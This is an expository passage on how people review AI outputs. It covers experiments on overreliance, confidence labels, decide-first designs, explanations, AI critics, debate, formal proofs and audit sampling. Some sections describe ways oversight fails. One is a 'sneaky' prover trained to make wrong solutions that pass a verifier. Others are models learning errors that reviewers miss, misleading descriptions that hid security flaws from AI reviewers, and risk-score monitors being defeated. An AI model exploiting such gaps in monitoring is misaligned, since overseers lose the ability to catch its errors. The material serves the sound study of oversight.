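People might override a confident AI because they underrate it, which Agarwal and colleagues call *AI neglect*, or because they overrate what they know or have found out themselves. To tell these apart, they ran a second experiment in September 2024, in which each person judged 40 statements under five different arrangements. The analysis has three steps:

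1. In one arrangement, people knew only the overall share of true statements. Differences between their probabilities therefore reflected their own information, and comparing the probabilities with the truth shows how much that information was worth.
2. In another arrangement, people also saw the AI's estimate, which may have led them to search less. The researchers allowed for this by using the time spent, clicks on a search link and reported use of other sources to estimate how good people's own information was.
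3. They then compared people's answers with the best way of combining both kinds of information.

People gave much too much weight to their own information and only slightly too little to the AI's. Combining the two perfectly would have raised their accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. Correcting only their overconfidence in their own information would have raised it by 1.7 points, and correcting only their underuse of the AI's information would have raised it by 0.1.

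A simpler model fitted to the same data shows how this leads people to override the AI. The model raises the odds from a person's own evidence to the power of 1.6 and the odds from the AI to the power of 0.8. Both powers should be 1 if the two sources are independent. Suppose true and false statements are equally common, the AI favours "true" by 3 to 1, and a person's own evidence favours "false" by 2 to 1. The statement is then 60% likely to be true, but the person treats their own evidence as 3 to 1 and the AI's as 2.4 to 1, so they conclude that it is probably false.

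Reduced effort did less harm than overconfidence. Seeing the AI's estimate cut the average time per statement from about 48 to 45 seconds, mostly on statements with confident AI estimates. People's own information became only 0.1 points less accurate overall, which could be chance, but 2.7 points less accurate on the few statements that the AI rated less than 25% likely to be true.

The analysis assumes that everyone combines evidence in the same way, and the researchers did not preregister this part of it. The finding also does not hold for every group. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight. In the simpler model, the powers were 0.87 for the radiologists' own evidence and 0.26 for the AI's. One hypothesis is that professionals know their own abilities but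 distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to it.

The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. In the interview *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them* (Krass, 2025), Moehring explains that this can make people less accurate when the AI is uncertain. The AI alone outperformed about three quarters of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average.

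### Letting the AI decide when it is confident

If people add value only where the AI is unsure, the best division of work gives those cases to people and the rest to the AI. Agarwal and colleagues tested this arrangement against others in the second experiment.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People decide everything, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
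| The AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| The AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.7% |
| The AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest with its estimate | 74.9% |

Showing people the AI's estimate on uncertain cases made no significant difference, presumably because an estimate near 50% contains little information.

The August 2026 version of the study includes predictions for a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was right on 86.4% of statements when it could search the web. The best division of statements between people and Sol would give people 13.9% of them, compared with 45.5% for GPT-4o. This division would be only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than full automation, down from 2.3 with GPT-4o. If people made the final decision on every statement, accuracy would fall to 83.0%, below Sol's accuracy alone. These predictions assume that people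 would respond to Sol's estimates as they did to GPT-4o's.

These results count all mistakes equally, so they may not apply to work where rare errors are serious. They also depend on the AI's confidence estimates being calibrated. An organisation would have to keep checking some of the automated cases to tell whether the AI's confidence was still justified.

### How the same reviewer can approve and reject too much

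The fact-checkers would have been more accurate if they had followed the AI's confident answers, so their problem was not simply too much trust in AI. A warning to trust it less would probably have made them less accurate. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* also found that people who were surer of their own answer were less likely to adopt a conflicting one from the AI. Each extra point of initial confidence lowered the odds of switching by about 42%, though some of these people were presumably right to keep their answer.

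Overrating one's own check can still lead to false approvals, because the reviewer gives the result too much weight whether or not the check finds an error. Suppose an AI errs 15% of the time and the reviewer uses the earlier 3-minute check, which catches 40% of errors and is worthwhile while the chance of error is above 7.5%. After one check that finds nothing, the chance of error is 9.6%, so the reviewer should check again. A reviewer who overrates the check as much as the fact-checkers overrated their own information (raising its likelihood ratio to the power of 1.6) will estimate the chance at 7.2% and approve the output.

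In another output from the same AI, the reviewer notices an odd-looking line, again four times as common in wrong outputs as in right ones. The output is still 59% likely to be right, but the reviewer puts the chance at 38% and rejects it. The figure of 1.6 comes from amateurs judging Wikipedia statements, so applying it to code review is only an illustration.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates how often people follow an AI from how well they choose when to follow it. This distinction explains how most of people's losses in many experiments can come from overreliance, even though they do worse with the AI than it does alone, which suggests that they rely on it too little.

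Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right on 70 of them. The person follows the AI on 60 questions, and it is right on 40 of those. They keep their own answer on the other 40 questions and are right on 10. They get 50 questions right in total, but would get 70 right by always following the AI. The person follows the AI too rarely and also accepts 20 of its wrong answers.

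If the evidence made it possible to tell which questions the AI had got right, a person who still followed it 60 times could get 90 answers right. The person falls 50 answers short of a perfect score, 40 because they chose the wrong times to follow the AI (*discrimination loss*) and 10 because they followed it too seldom (*reliance loss*). Encouraging this person to trust the AI more, or to trust it less, would do little to reduce the larger loss.

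### Learning what an AI's confidence means

An AI that reports how sure it is could help people choose those occasions, if its confidence is informative and people know how to read it. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn to correct misleading confidence scores. Their 200 participants watched moving coloured dots for a second, then saw an AI's judgment of which colour had the most dots, with a confidence score. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning what the scores meant.

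The AI was right half the time. Its confidence was reasonable for one group of participants, too high for a second, and too low for a third. For a fourth group it was reversed, so high confidence was a sign of error. The table compares the first ten of 50 trials with the last ten for three of the groups.

| AI's confidence | Accuracy | Wrong AI answers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% → 86% | 48% → 18% |
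| Too high | 55% → 87% | 62% → 19% |
| Reversed | 42% → 69% | 68% → 35% |

Participants with an underconfident AI improved about as much as those with an overconfident one. Li and Steyvers also measured *expected calibration error*:

Σ (*n*ₘ/*n*) × |*a*ₘ − *h*ₘ|.

Here *m* is a confidence level the AI reported, *n*ₘ is the number of trials at that level, and *n* is the total number of trials. *a*ₘ is the share of trials at that level in which the AI was right, and *h*ₘ is the share in which people judged it right. If the AI was right on 60% of the trials where it reported 80% confidence, and people judged it right on 90% of them, the gap at that level is 30 percentage points. The error fell significantly in all four groups.

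Reversed confidence was the hardest to learn. In the last 20 trials, 44% of participants in that group were still right at most 60% of the time, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups. People seem to start out believing that a more confident AI is more likely to be right, and many struggled to give up that belief.

The experiment made learning unusually easy because feedback followed every judgment and the scores were informative enough for an ideal observer to be right 97% of the time. A reviewer who hears about a missed fault months later, or never, has little chance to learn this way.

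Without feedback, people tend to accept an AI's stated confidence as accurate. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, by Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 184 people solved 20 logic puzzles, answering each one first and then seeing advice that supposedly came from an AI. The advice was right on ten puzzles and came with a label of high, medium or low confidence. On eight puzzles, right advice was labelled high confidence or wrong advice was labelled low, and participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the advice. On seven puzzles the label was misleading, and accuracy rose by only 2 points.

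The design partly produces this contrast, because anyone who follows confident advice and ignores hesitant advice will do well in the first case and badly in the second. The contrast is therefore better evidence that people used the labels than of how much a calibrated AI would help. The puzzles also differed between the two cases and came in a fixed order, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles. Fregosi and colleagues found that participants rated advice as slightly more useful when its confidence label matched its accuracy (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). The level of confidence made a larger difference, with high-confidence advice rated 2.48 and low-confidence advice 1.87.

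Confidence labels cannot help reviewers find errors that the AI does not detect. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) tested a method that rewrote language models' least confident answers to sound uncertain, so that people would be more sceptical of them. The method did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones, because the models were often at least as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

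## Changes to the single review

Confidence labels do not change how the reviewer checks an answer. Other designs do, by changing when the AI's answer appears, what the reviewer sees beside it, or what the reviewer must do before approving it. A useful test of these designs measures how many errors reviewers catch, how many correct answers they reject, and how long they take. Few experiments report all three, but readers can often calculate the missing figures from the published averages.

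### Deciding first and other forced pauses

An AI's answer can influence what a reviewer remembers and looks up. *Deciding first* is meant to prevent this by having the reviewer record a judgment before seeing the answer. It is one of several *cognitive forcing functions*, designs that interrupt people before they can accept an answer automatically. These designs come from fields such as medicine, where a doctor may have to consider an alternative before settling on a diagnosis.

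Much of the later work builds on *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). In its experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. Results for the three kinds of pause did not differ significantly, so the table combines them.

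| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forced pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong ingredient accepted | | 64% | 48% |

The pauses recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost to wrong suggestions. But overall accuracy hardly changed, so people must have done worse on meals where the AI was right. The averages imply that they picked the right ingredient on about 72% of those meals when they saw the suggestion at once, and on about 67% after a pause. This estimate is rough because the averages are rounded and adjusted, but a five-point drop is plausible if the pauses made people more suspicious of the AI.

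Whether a pause helps overall depends on how often the AI errs. With a gain of 19 points when the AI is wrong and a loss of five when it is right, a pause improves accuracy only if the AI errs more than about 21% of the time. If a false approval does four times as much damage as a false rejection, a pause is worthwhile once the AI errs more than about 6% of the time.

Participants rated the system as more complex when it made them pause (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but they did not find the task significantly harder. The better people did when the AI was wrong, the less they tended to trust the system or want to use it. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes the researcher Riva, who expects professionals in high-stakes fields to tolerate this friction and ordinary users to abandon it. Users' dislike matters even where accuracy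 improves, because a design can't protect anyone once people switch it off.

Later tests have given mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles that language models play in decisions, cites work in which such designs may have made automation bias worse. According to *Justified or Just Convincing?*, forcing designs reduce overreliance without making people better at choosing when to rely on the AI, as in the meal experiment. In the alien-medicine experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, deciding first took longer under time pressure.

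*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) varied when 70 American doctors received advice from a version of GPT-4 set up to discuss diagnoses. One group could consult the AI from the start of each written case. The other first worked out an answer with ordinary medical references, then received the AI's opinion along with a comparison and critique of the two.

The doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% and those who decided first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient, the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher. Those who decided first took 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for the others. The difference in time was significant only after the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the procedure.

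Despite this result, deciding first may still prevent false approvals. Nobody planted errors in the AI's opinions, and the AI alone scored nearly 90%, well above the 75% that doctors reached before consulting it. When advice is that good, people who keep their own first answer usually do worse. The trial is therefore better evidence about the drawbacks of deciding first than about the errors it prevents. Even with such good advice, scores on the diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases after doctors saw the AI's opinion, though they rose in 52.

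The trial also showed that when reviewers decide first, their answers can influence the AI's if the AI sees them. Doctors who decided first pasted their answers into the chat, and the AI had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering them. Yet in a sample of 29 such cases, the AI's list of diagnoses contained all three of the doctor's in 48%, compared with only 3% of cases when the AI had not seen a doctor's answer. A doctor who took the AI's agreement as confirmation would partly have been counting their own opinion twice. To keep the two judgments independent, the system has to hide the reviewer's answer from the AI until the AI has given its own.

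### Asking for reasons against

A reviewer who decides first can still look only for evidence that supports the decision. Another approach is to require the reviewer to look for faults, for instance by naming the most likely one before approving. The reviewer of the discount-code change might write "a customer enters two codes" and then follow that case through the basket and the payments file.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested two questions of this kind. Its 214 participants reviewed an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error: a wrong step, a missing step or some irrelevant steps. After a first look, one group had to pick a step and say what the AI had assumed in choosing it. Another group had to pick the most critical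 step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both questions, and a control group only clicked "Proceed".

People who named an assumption accepted fewer faulty drafts than people who answered the what-if question. The reported effect size corresponds to a gap of at most about 19 percentage points. But no group differed significantly from the control group, so the experiment does not show that either question is better than no question.

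In a second analysis, which adjusted for the task and for participants' traits, naming an assumption instead lowered the odds of accurate feedback by 55% compared with the control group. People also did better on the tasks with errors in this analysis, but worse in the raw figures. Both reversals would make sense if the analysis had treated inaccurate feedback as its outcome, but Ghosh and colleagues do not suggest this, and the two sets of results remain hard to reconcile.

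The questions did not noticeably increase the effort people reported or lead them to reject significantly more error-free drafts. Participants thought the what-if question was more helpful, but those who answered it missed more errors. *Is That Clear?* (2026) mentions an earlier study in which questions that prompted people to reason about an AI's answer helped them spot flawed claims. How well such questions work may depend a good deal on their wording and the task.

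The reviewer can also read an argument for each possible answer. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave 80 people claims that others had written to be hard to verify. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them true, with one of five kinds of help. GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations and arguments, and its verdicts were right for 78% of the claims.

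| What people read with the claim | Right when the AI's verdict was right | Right when the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| The AI's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| An AI argument for each side | 73% | 56% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Passages, plus the AI's verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Reading both arguments instead of one explanation made people more accurate when the AI was wrong and less accurate when it was right. By these figures, reading both arguments gives higher accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than 40% of the time. Recchia and colleagues found a similar trade-off when people read two arguments before questioning a chatbot.

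Wikipedia passages gave about as much protection as the two arguments, but people took 2.5 minutes per claim to read them, compared with one minute for an explanation. Adding the AI's verdict to the passages saved no time and led people to accept more of its wrong verdicts. With only 16 people in each group, the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

The way people used the two arguments suggests this protection may not last. Most often they chose the side that seemed more convincing. In 27% of the judgments they explained, however, they noticed that both sides reached the same conclusion, because GPT-3.5 had failed to argue for the false one. A more capable model would fail this way less often and could argue better for a false claim.

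### Making a check cheaper

Pauses and questions add to the reviewer's work, but other designs reduce it. The 3-minute check described earlier is worthwhile if more than 7.5% of outputs are wrong. Shortening it to one minute would lower that threshold to 2.5%. A reviewer who had good reason to skip the longer check might then do the shorter one without being prompted.

By this reasoning, an explanation should reduce false approvals only if checking it is easier than working out the answer. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) tested this with mazes. In the first study, 340 people chose which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Half saw only the AI's answer, and the other half also saw its proposed path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

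The highlighted path made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but in the largest ones (50 by 50 squares) it led people to accept fewer wrong answers. People can solve a small maze about as fast as they can check a path through it. In a large maze, following a path to see whether it hits a wall is much faster than solving the maze.

The form of the explanation mattered too. When Vasconcelos and colleagues wrote the path out as directions ("left, up, right"), people accepted about as many wrong answers as they did with no explanation. In a small exploratory study, the researchers coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer.

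Vasconcelos and colleagues had made sure that every wrong answer came with a path that exposed the error. A language model, however, can support a wrong answer with reasoning that has no visible flaw. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation is useful only as far as it lets a person verify the answer, and that most tasks do not allow easy verification however the AI explains itself. If this is right, the maze results apply to a minority of work, though that minority may grow if people redesign tasks to make checking easier.

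*To Believe or Not To Believe* shows that two ways of saving reviewers time can have very different results. Its 162 participants checked answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from science articles, such as where a study took place. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three passages that best matched the answer, and a third had a language model's explanation of the answer.

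The researchers report accuracy and the share of answers that people accepted, from which the detection rate follows. If people accept a share *a* of right answers and a share *b* of wrong ones, then

acceptance = 0.7*a* + 0.3*b* and accuracy = 0.7*a* + 0.3(1 − *b*).

| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgment | 46 | 33 | 25 |
| Accuracy | 86% | 83% | 81% |
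| Answers accepted | 72% | 65% | 87% |
| Detection rate (1 − *b*) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| False rejections (1 − *a*) | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Accepted answers that were right | 89% | 91% | 79% |

The three groups did not differ significantly in accuracy and felt about equally sure. But people who read AI explanations missed 60% of the wrong answers, while those who read passages missed about 19%. The explanations saved 20 seconds per answer, mostly because people found them persuasive and accepted the answer.

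The difference probably comes from how each aid affects reviewers when the answer is wrong. A passage about camera traps in Scotland contradicts an answer about drones in Canada, no matter who chose the passage. But the researchers had asked the language model to justify the answer, right or wrong, and it usually did. Passages can, however, leave out something the reviewer needs. For answers that summarised several parts of the article, people were most accurate with the full text, although its advantage over passages was not statistically significant.

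Other work also supports showing people where a claim comes from. *Is That Clear?* cites a study by Kim and colleagues in which sources helped people reject a chatbot's wrong answers, while explanations could make them rely on the chatbot more. Both sources and explanations made people less willing to ask follow-up questions. For longer work, *AI Watchdog* describes an experiment in which an AI split a data analysis into smaller goals and stated assumptions that people could edit, which made its output easier to verify and correct.

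Developers can also train a model to write solutions that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI did this with school mathematics problems. They trained three kinds of model in turn:

- A small verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
- A "helpful" prover earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
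- A "sneaky" prover earns a reward for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts, which gives the verifier practice at spotting deception.

As training went on, people with limited time judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and the sneaky prover's less accurately. Training for right answers alone could make solutions harder to follow. The approach might remedy the problem Wen and colleagues raised, that a model may learn to produce errors its reviewers miss. But school mathematics has known answers, so the developers can tell the verifier which solutions were wrong. They often cannot do this for a legal opinion or a large code change.

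### When a computer checks every step

A formal proof is the extreme case of an output that is easy to check. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he found with the company's AI, Claude. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026) reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks that each step follows from earlier ones. Lean's community certified the proof the day after its release, following several independent checks. Reading it at ten lines a minute for 2,000 hours a year would take a person 14 years.

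A reader who wants to know whether the result is true has to check that the formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof rests only on accepted axioms, but doesn't need to read the 17 million lines. The first check takes some care, because if the file defined the hypothesis's central function wrongly, the computer might correctly certify a theorem about some other function. People also have to trust the checking program, which is a reason to run several independent checks, as the community did.

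This removes the limits of time and memory from one part of the review, since the computer compares line 12 with line 16 million as easily as with line 13. The same method can apply to software. A developer could state that no order may use more than one discount code, and an AI could supply a proof that the code obeys this rule. The reviewer would read one sentence instead of 600 lines. But the proof would not cover refunds if nobody thought to write a rule about them, so the reviewer would still depend on which cases came to mind. Much AI work, such as a summary or a diagnosis, has no formal statement to prove.

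### AI critics and debate

When no proof is available, a second AI can read the output and point out faults. This *critic* could raise cases the reviewer would not have thought of. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI report that critic models found more bugs in code than paid human reviewers did, but also reported bugs that did not exist. Teams of a person and a critic found about as many bugs as the critic alone, with fewer false reports.

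Whether a critic helps depends on what the reviewer does with its objections. Suppose a critic objects to 70% of wrong outputs and 20% of right ones, and 10% of the AI's outputs are wrong. Among 1,000 outputs, the critic will object to 70 wrong ones and 180 right ones. A reviewer who always defers to the critic rejects those 180 right outputs and approves the other 30 wrong ones without looking at them.

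A reviewer could instead investigate every objection and approve everything else. The earlier check finds 40 of the 100 errors without a critic. To match that, this reviewer would have to confirm 40 of the 70 sound objections, or 57%, which should be feasible if the critique shows exactly where the fault is. Even a perfect reviewer would catch no more than the critic's 70% of errors, unless they also checked outputs the critic did not object to.

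The fact-extraction experiment gives some idea of how strongly people defer. Participants who saw AI explanations were told that a different AI would check each answer and say whether it was correct. This supposed checker mostly defended the answers, and participants accepted 60% of the wrong ones. They also trusted the AI that gave the answers more than the other groups did. An organisation that adds a critic should therefore not ask it to justify the output, and should measure how often people approve errors the critic missed.

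Critics can also rely too much on other tools. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, studied language models that look for security flaws in code with the help of a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. They gave the models pairs of functions, one flawed and one repaired, and varied the analyser's notes. Some notes wrongly listed a missing safeguard as present, and others wrongly listed an existing safeguard as missing. They ran 16,572 audits with eleven model configurations.

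The models tended to accept notes that reported no problem, and false assurances lowered their detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. They checked notes that reported a problem, and false alarms never significantly lowered accuracy because the models looked for the safeguard and found it. True notes raised accuracy by only about 2 points, which could be chance.

The same weakness could affect a critic reviewing the discount-code change. If the coding agent's summary says all inputs have been validated, a critic that reads the summary may believe it, which would give the reviewer two reassurances from one source. Liu and Gao cite work by Alexopoulos and colleagues, who wrote misleading descriptions for code changes and refined them until they hid 32 of 33 real security flaws from AI reviewers.

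Instructions to be careful did not reliably help the auditors, and the best one failed when Liu and Gao tried it on new code. It worked better to add a separate step in which a model first compared each note with the code, and then to show the auditor which notes were false. This raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points for one model and by half as much for a second, though the second gain could be due to chance. In a small pilot that turned the notes into a checklist, the model judged only five or six of 30 pairs correctly, compared with 10 without notes, because it declared more code safe after working through the list.

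Code is a favourable case for critics because a person can usually confirm a reported bug. Research plans are harder to judge. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. With so few pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026), two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. A reviewer who deferred to such a critic would gain almost nothing.

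In a *debate*, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person judges between them. The hope is that each will expose the other's false claims, so the judge only has to settle the points in dispute. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) reports an experiment in which people answered questions about stories they could not read. They were right 88% of the time after reading a debate and 60% without any help.

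Si and colleagues compare their two opposing arguments to a single-turn debate, but people gained much less from them than from the debates in Khan and colleagues' experiment. One difference is that neither side in Si and colleagues' experiment could answer the other. Another is that Khan and colleagues' debaters could quote the story, and the judge could see which quotations were genuine. This gave the judge some evidence that did not require trusting either AI, much as the passages did in the fact-extraction experiment. Debate also looks better when compared with no help at all than it would if compared with a reviewer who can read the source.

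### Judging an error range

One design that follows from the theory of small samples is to change the question reviewers are asked. In the experiment on country populations, people were less overconfident about a range someone else had produced than about their own. A review form could therefore give a range and ask how likely it is to contain the true value, instead of asking the reviewer for a range.

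The idea works better for some quantities, such as repair times, than for others, such as error rates. Suppose the form states that repairing a missed fault takes between 10 and 90 minutes. A reviewer who remembers four faults, three of which had repair times in that range, would be 75% sure of the range and would have noticed that the fourth fell outside it. But if the form gives an error rate of 2 to 8%, no single remembered output can fall inside or outside that range, because each output is either right or wrong. The reviewer would have to remember error rates for several similar AIs, which few people know.

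If the AI under review supplies the range, its numbers may influence which cases the reviewer remembers, and judging a range may no longer be better than producing one. A range based on the organisation's own seeded errors would be safer. Nobody appears to have tested the proposal with people reviewing AI output. An experiment could randomly assign reviewers to state a range or judge one, then compare their confidence and the number of errors they approve. It would need both measures because better calibration about repair times might not change what reviewers accept.

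### The designs side by side

Figures marked with an asterisk are calculations from published averages.

| Design | What it targets | Evidence | Size of effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding first or another pause | The AI's answer steering the check | 199 people judging meals; later tests mixed | Wrong suggestions accepted: 64% → 48% | About 5 points less accuracy when the AI is right*; often more time; seems more complex |
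| Naming an assumption in the AI's plan | Looking only for support | 214 people reviewing plans and drafts | No significant difference from asking nothing | No clear rise in effort or false rejections |
| Reading a case for each answer | Looking only for support | 16 people per group checking claims | Right when the AI is wrong: 35% → 56% | Right when the AI is right: 87% → 73% |
| Source passages instead of the full text | Time per check | 162 people checking extracted facts | Detection rate: 74% → 81%* | 13 seconds saved; false rejections: 9% → 16%* |
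| AI explanation instead of the full text | Time per check | The same 162 people | Detection rate: 74% → 40%* | 20 seconds saved; false rejections: 9% → 2%* |
| Explanation that exposes its own errors | Effort of verifying | Mazes | Fewer wrong answers accepted in large mazes; none in the clearest version (15 people) | Few tasks allow it |
| Training solutions to be checkable | Effort of verifying | School mathematics, reviewers short of time | Reviewers became more accurate during training | Extra training; needs known answers |
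| Formal proof | Checking the steps | Riemann hypothesis, 17 million lines | A computer checks every step | Someone must write the proof; people still check the statement and assumptions |
| AI critic | Faults that do not come to mind | Bugs in code; safety proposals | More bugs found than by paid reviewers; 60% agreement with experts at best on proposals | Invented faults; false assurance if the reviewer defers |
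| AI debate | Faults that do not come to mind | Questions about hidden stories | Right answers: 60% → 88%, compared with no help | Time to read both sides |
| Judging a stated range | Overconfidence from few cases | Country populations only | Untested in AI review | Unknown |

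## Spreading limited review time over many outputs

A reviewer with a long queue must decide how many minutes to give each output and whether to leave some unread. Dividing the same hours differently can more than double the number of errors caught, or halve it.

### Four hundred minutes

Suppose a reviewer has 400 minutes for 200 outputs, 10 of which are wrong. A two-minute look catches 20% of errors and a 20-minute check catches 90%. The organisation uses every output the reviewer does not reject, including those nobody has opened.

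The reviewer could look briefly at every output, check 20 picked at random, or check the 20 with the highest risk scores. The score might depend on the AI's stated confidence, the length of a code change, or whether the change touches payments. Suppose the 20 highest-scoring outputs contain six of the ten errors.

| Plan | Errors among the outputs reviewed | Errors caught | Errors that go through |
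|---|---|---|---|
| Two minutes on each of the 200 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 20 minutes on 20 random outputs | 1 on average | 0.9 | 9.1 |
| 20 minutes on the 20 riskiest outputs | 6 | 5.4 | 4.6 |

The thorough check takes ten times as long as the quick look but catches only 4.5 times as many errors, so it is the better use of time only on outputs at least 2.2 times as likely as average to be wrong. The 20 riskiest outputs are well above that threshold, at six times the average. If some errors would do far more damage than others, the score should be the chance of an error times the loss it would cause, as in the earlier formula for the value of a check.

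Random checks catch the fewest errors, but they estimate the AI's error rate without bias. On average they find errors in 4.5% of the outputs checked, and dividing by the detection rate of 90% gives the true rate of 5%. Quick looks find errors in 1% of outputs, which also gives 5% if the reviewer knows that these catch only one error in five. A reviewer who thinks quick looks catch two in five will estimate an error rate of 2.5%. Checks of the riskiest outputs find errors in 27% of them, but that rate doesn't apply to the other 180 outputs.

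### When the risk score is poor

If the 20 highest-scoring outputs contain three of the ten errors, thorough checks catch 2.7 on average, still more than quick looks at everything. If they contain two, thorough checks catch 1.8, fewer than quick looks would. If the score is no better than random selection, thorough checks catch 0.9, and if it rates every wrong output as safe, they catch none.

Training on human approval can favour the errors that reviewers miss. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues this about AI agents that do safety research, but does not test it. If a risk score reflects what people find suspicious, the same training would move errors into low-scoring outputs.

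A failing score is also hard to notice. Suppose a reviewer who used to catch five or six errors a day now catches one. The AI may have improved, so that the whole batch contains fewer than two errors. Or the AI may still make ten, but since the last update only one of them has received a high score. The high-scoring outputs look the same in both cases, but about 0.4% of the low-scoring outputs are wrong if the AI has improved, compared with 5% if the score has failed.

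To find out whether low-scoring outputs contain errors, the reviewer has to keep checking some of them at random. Suppose that each day the reviewer checks the 15 riskiest outputs, which contain five errors, and five others chosen at random from the rest. They catch about 4.6 errors a day instead of 5.4. After 12 days they have checked 60 low-scoring outputs, and if 5% of those are wrong, there is a 94% chance that they have found at least one error. Random checks protect against a score that ranks the wrong outputs as risky, but not against errors that a thorough check also misses.

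Human review inside AI companies depends nearly entirely on which outputs are selected for it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, compiles figures Anthropic has published about its most-used internal platform. Automatic monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work a week, and people review about 50. The monitors flag only one or two records in a thousand, so those 50 come from a total of 50 to 100 million records a week.

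### What a clean audit proves

Suppose a reviewer thoroughly checks *n* random outputs and finds no errors. If the error rate is *p* and the checks miss nothing, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper limit on the error rate:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true error rate were above the limit, fewer than one audit in twenty would find no errors.

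| Clean checks | Upper limit on the error rate | Time at 20 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 20 | 14% | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| 60 | 4.9% | 20 hours |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 hours |

Even if sixty checks find no errors, the true error rate could still be almost 5%. If the checks miss some errors, dividing this upper limit by the detection rate raises it to 5.4% for thorough checks and 24% for quick looks.

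In the 400-minute example, an audit of 20 random outputs finds no errors about 40% of the time, even though one output in twenty is wrong. Such a result shows only that the error rate is probably below about 15%.

An audit log is a better basis for confidence than memory because it records a random sample of known size. But it applies only to the kind of work it covers, and a new version of the AI may need a new count. It is also little use against rare disasters, since it takes 1,000 hours of checks that find no faults to show that a fault occurs in fewer than one output in a thousand.

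### More time for doubtful answers

The idea of dividing a reviewer's time according to the AI's confidence comes from *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), by Rastogi and colleagues. In their first experiment, 47 people predicted whether students had passed a class, with an AI's prediction on the screen. The researchers had reversed eight of the AI's 36 predictions to create errors people could notice. Participants disagreed with 48% of the reversed predictions when given 10 seconds and 67% when given 25.

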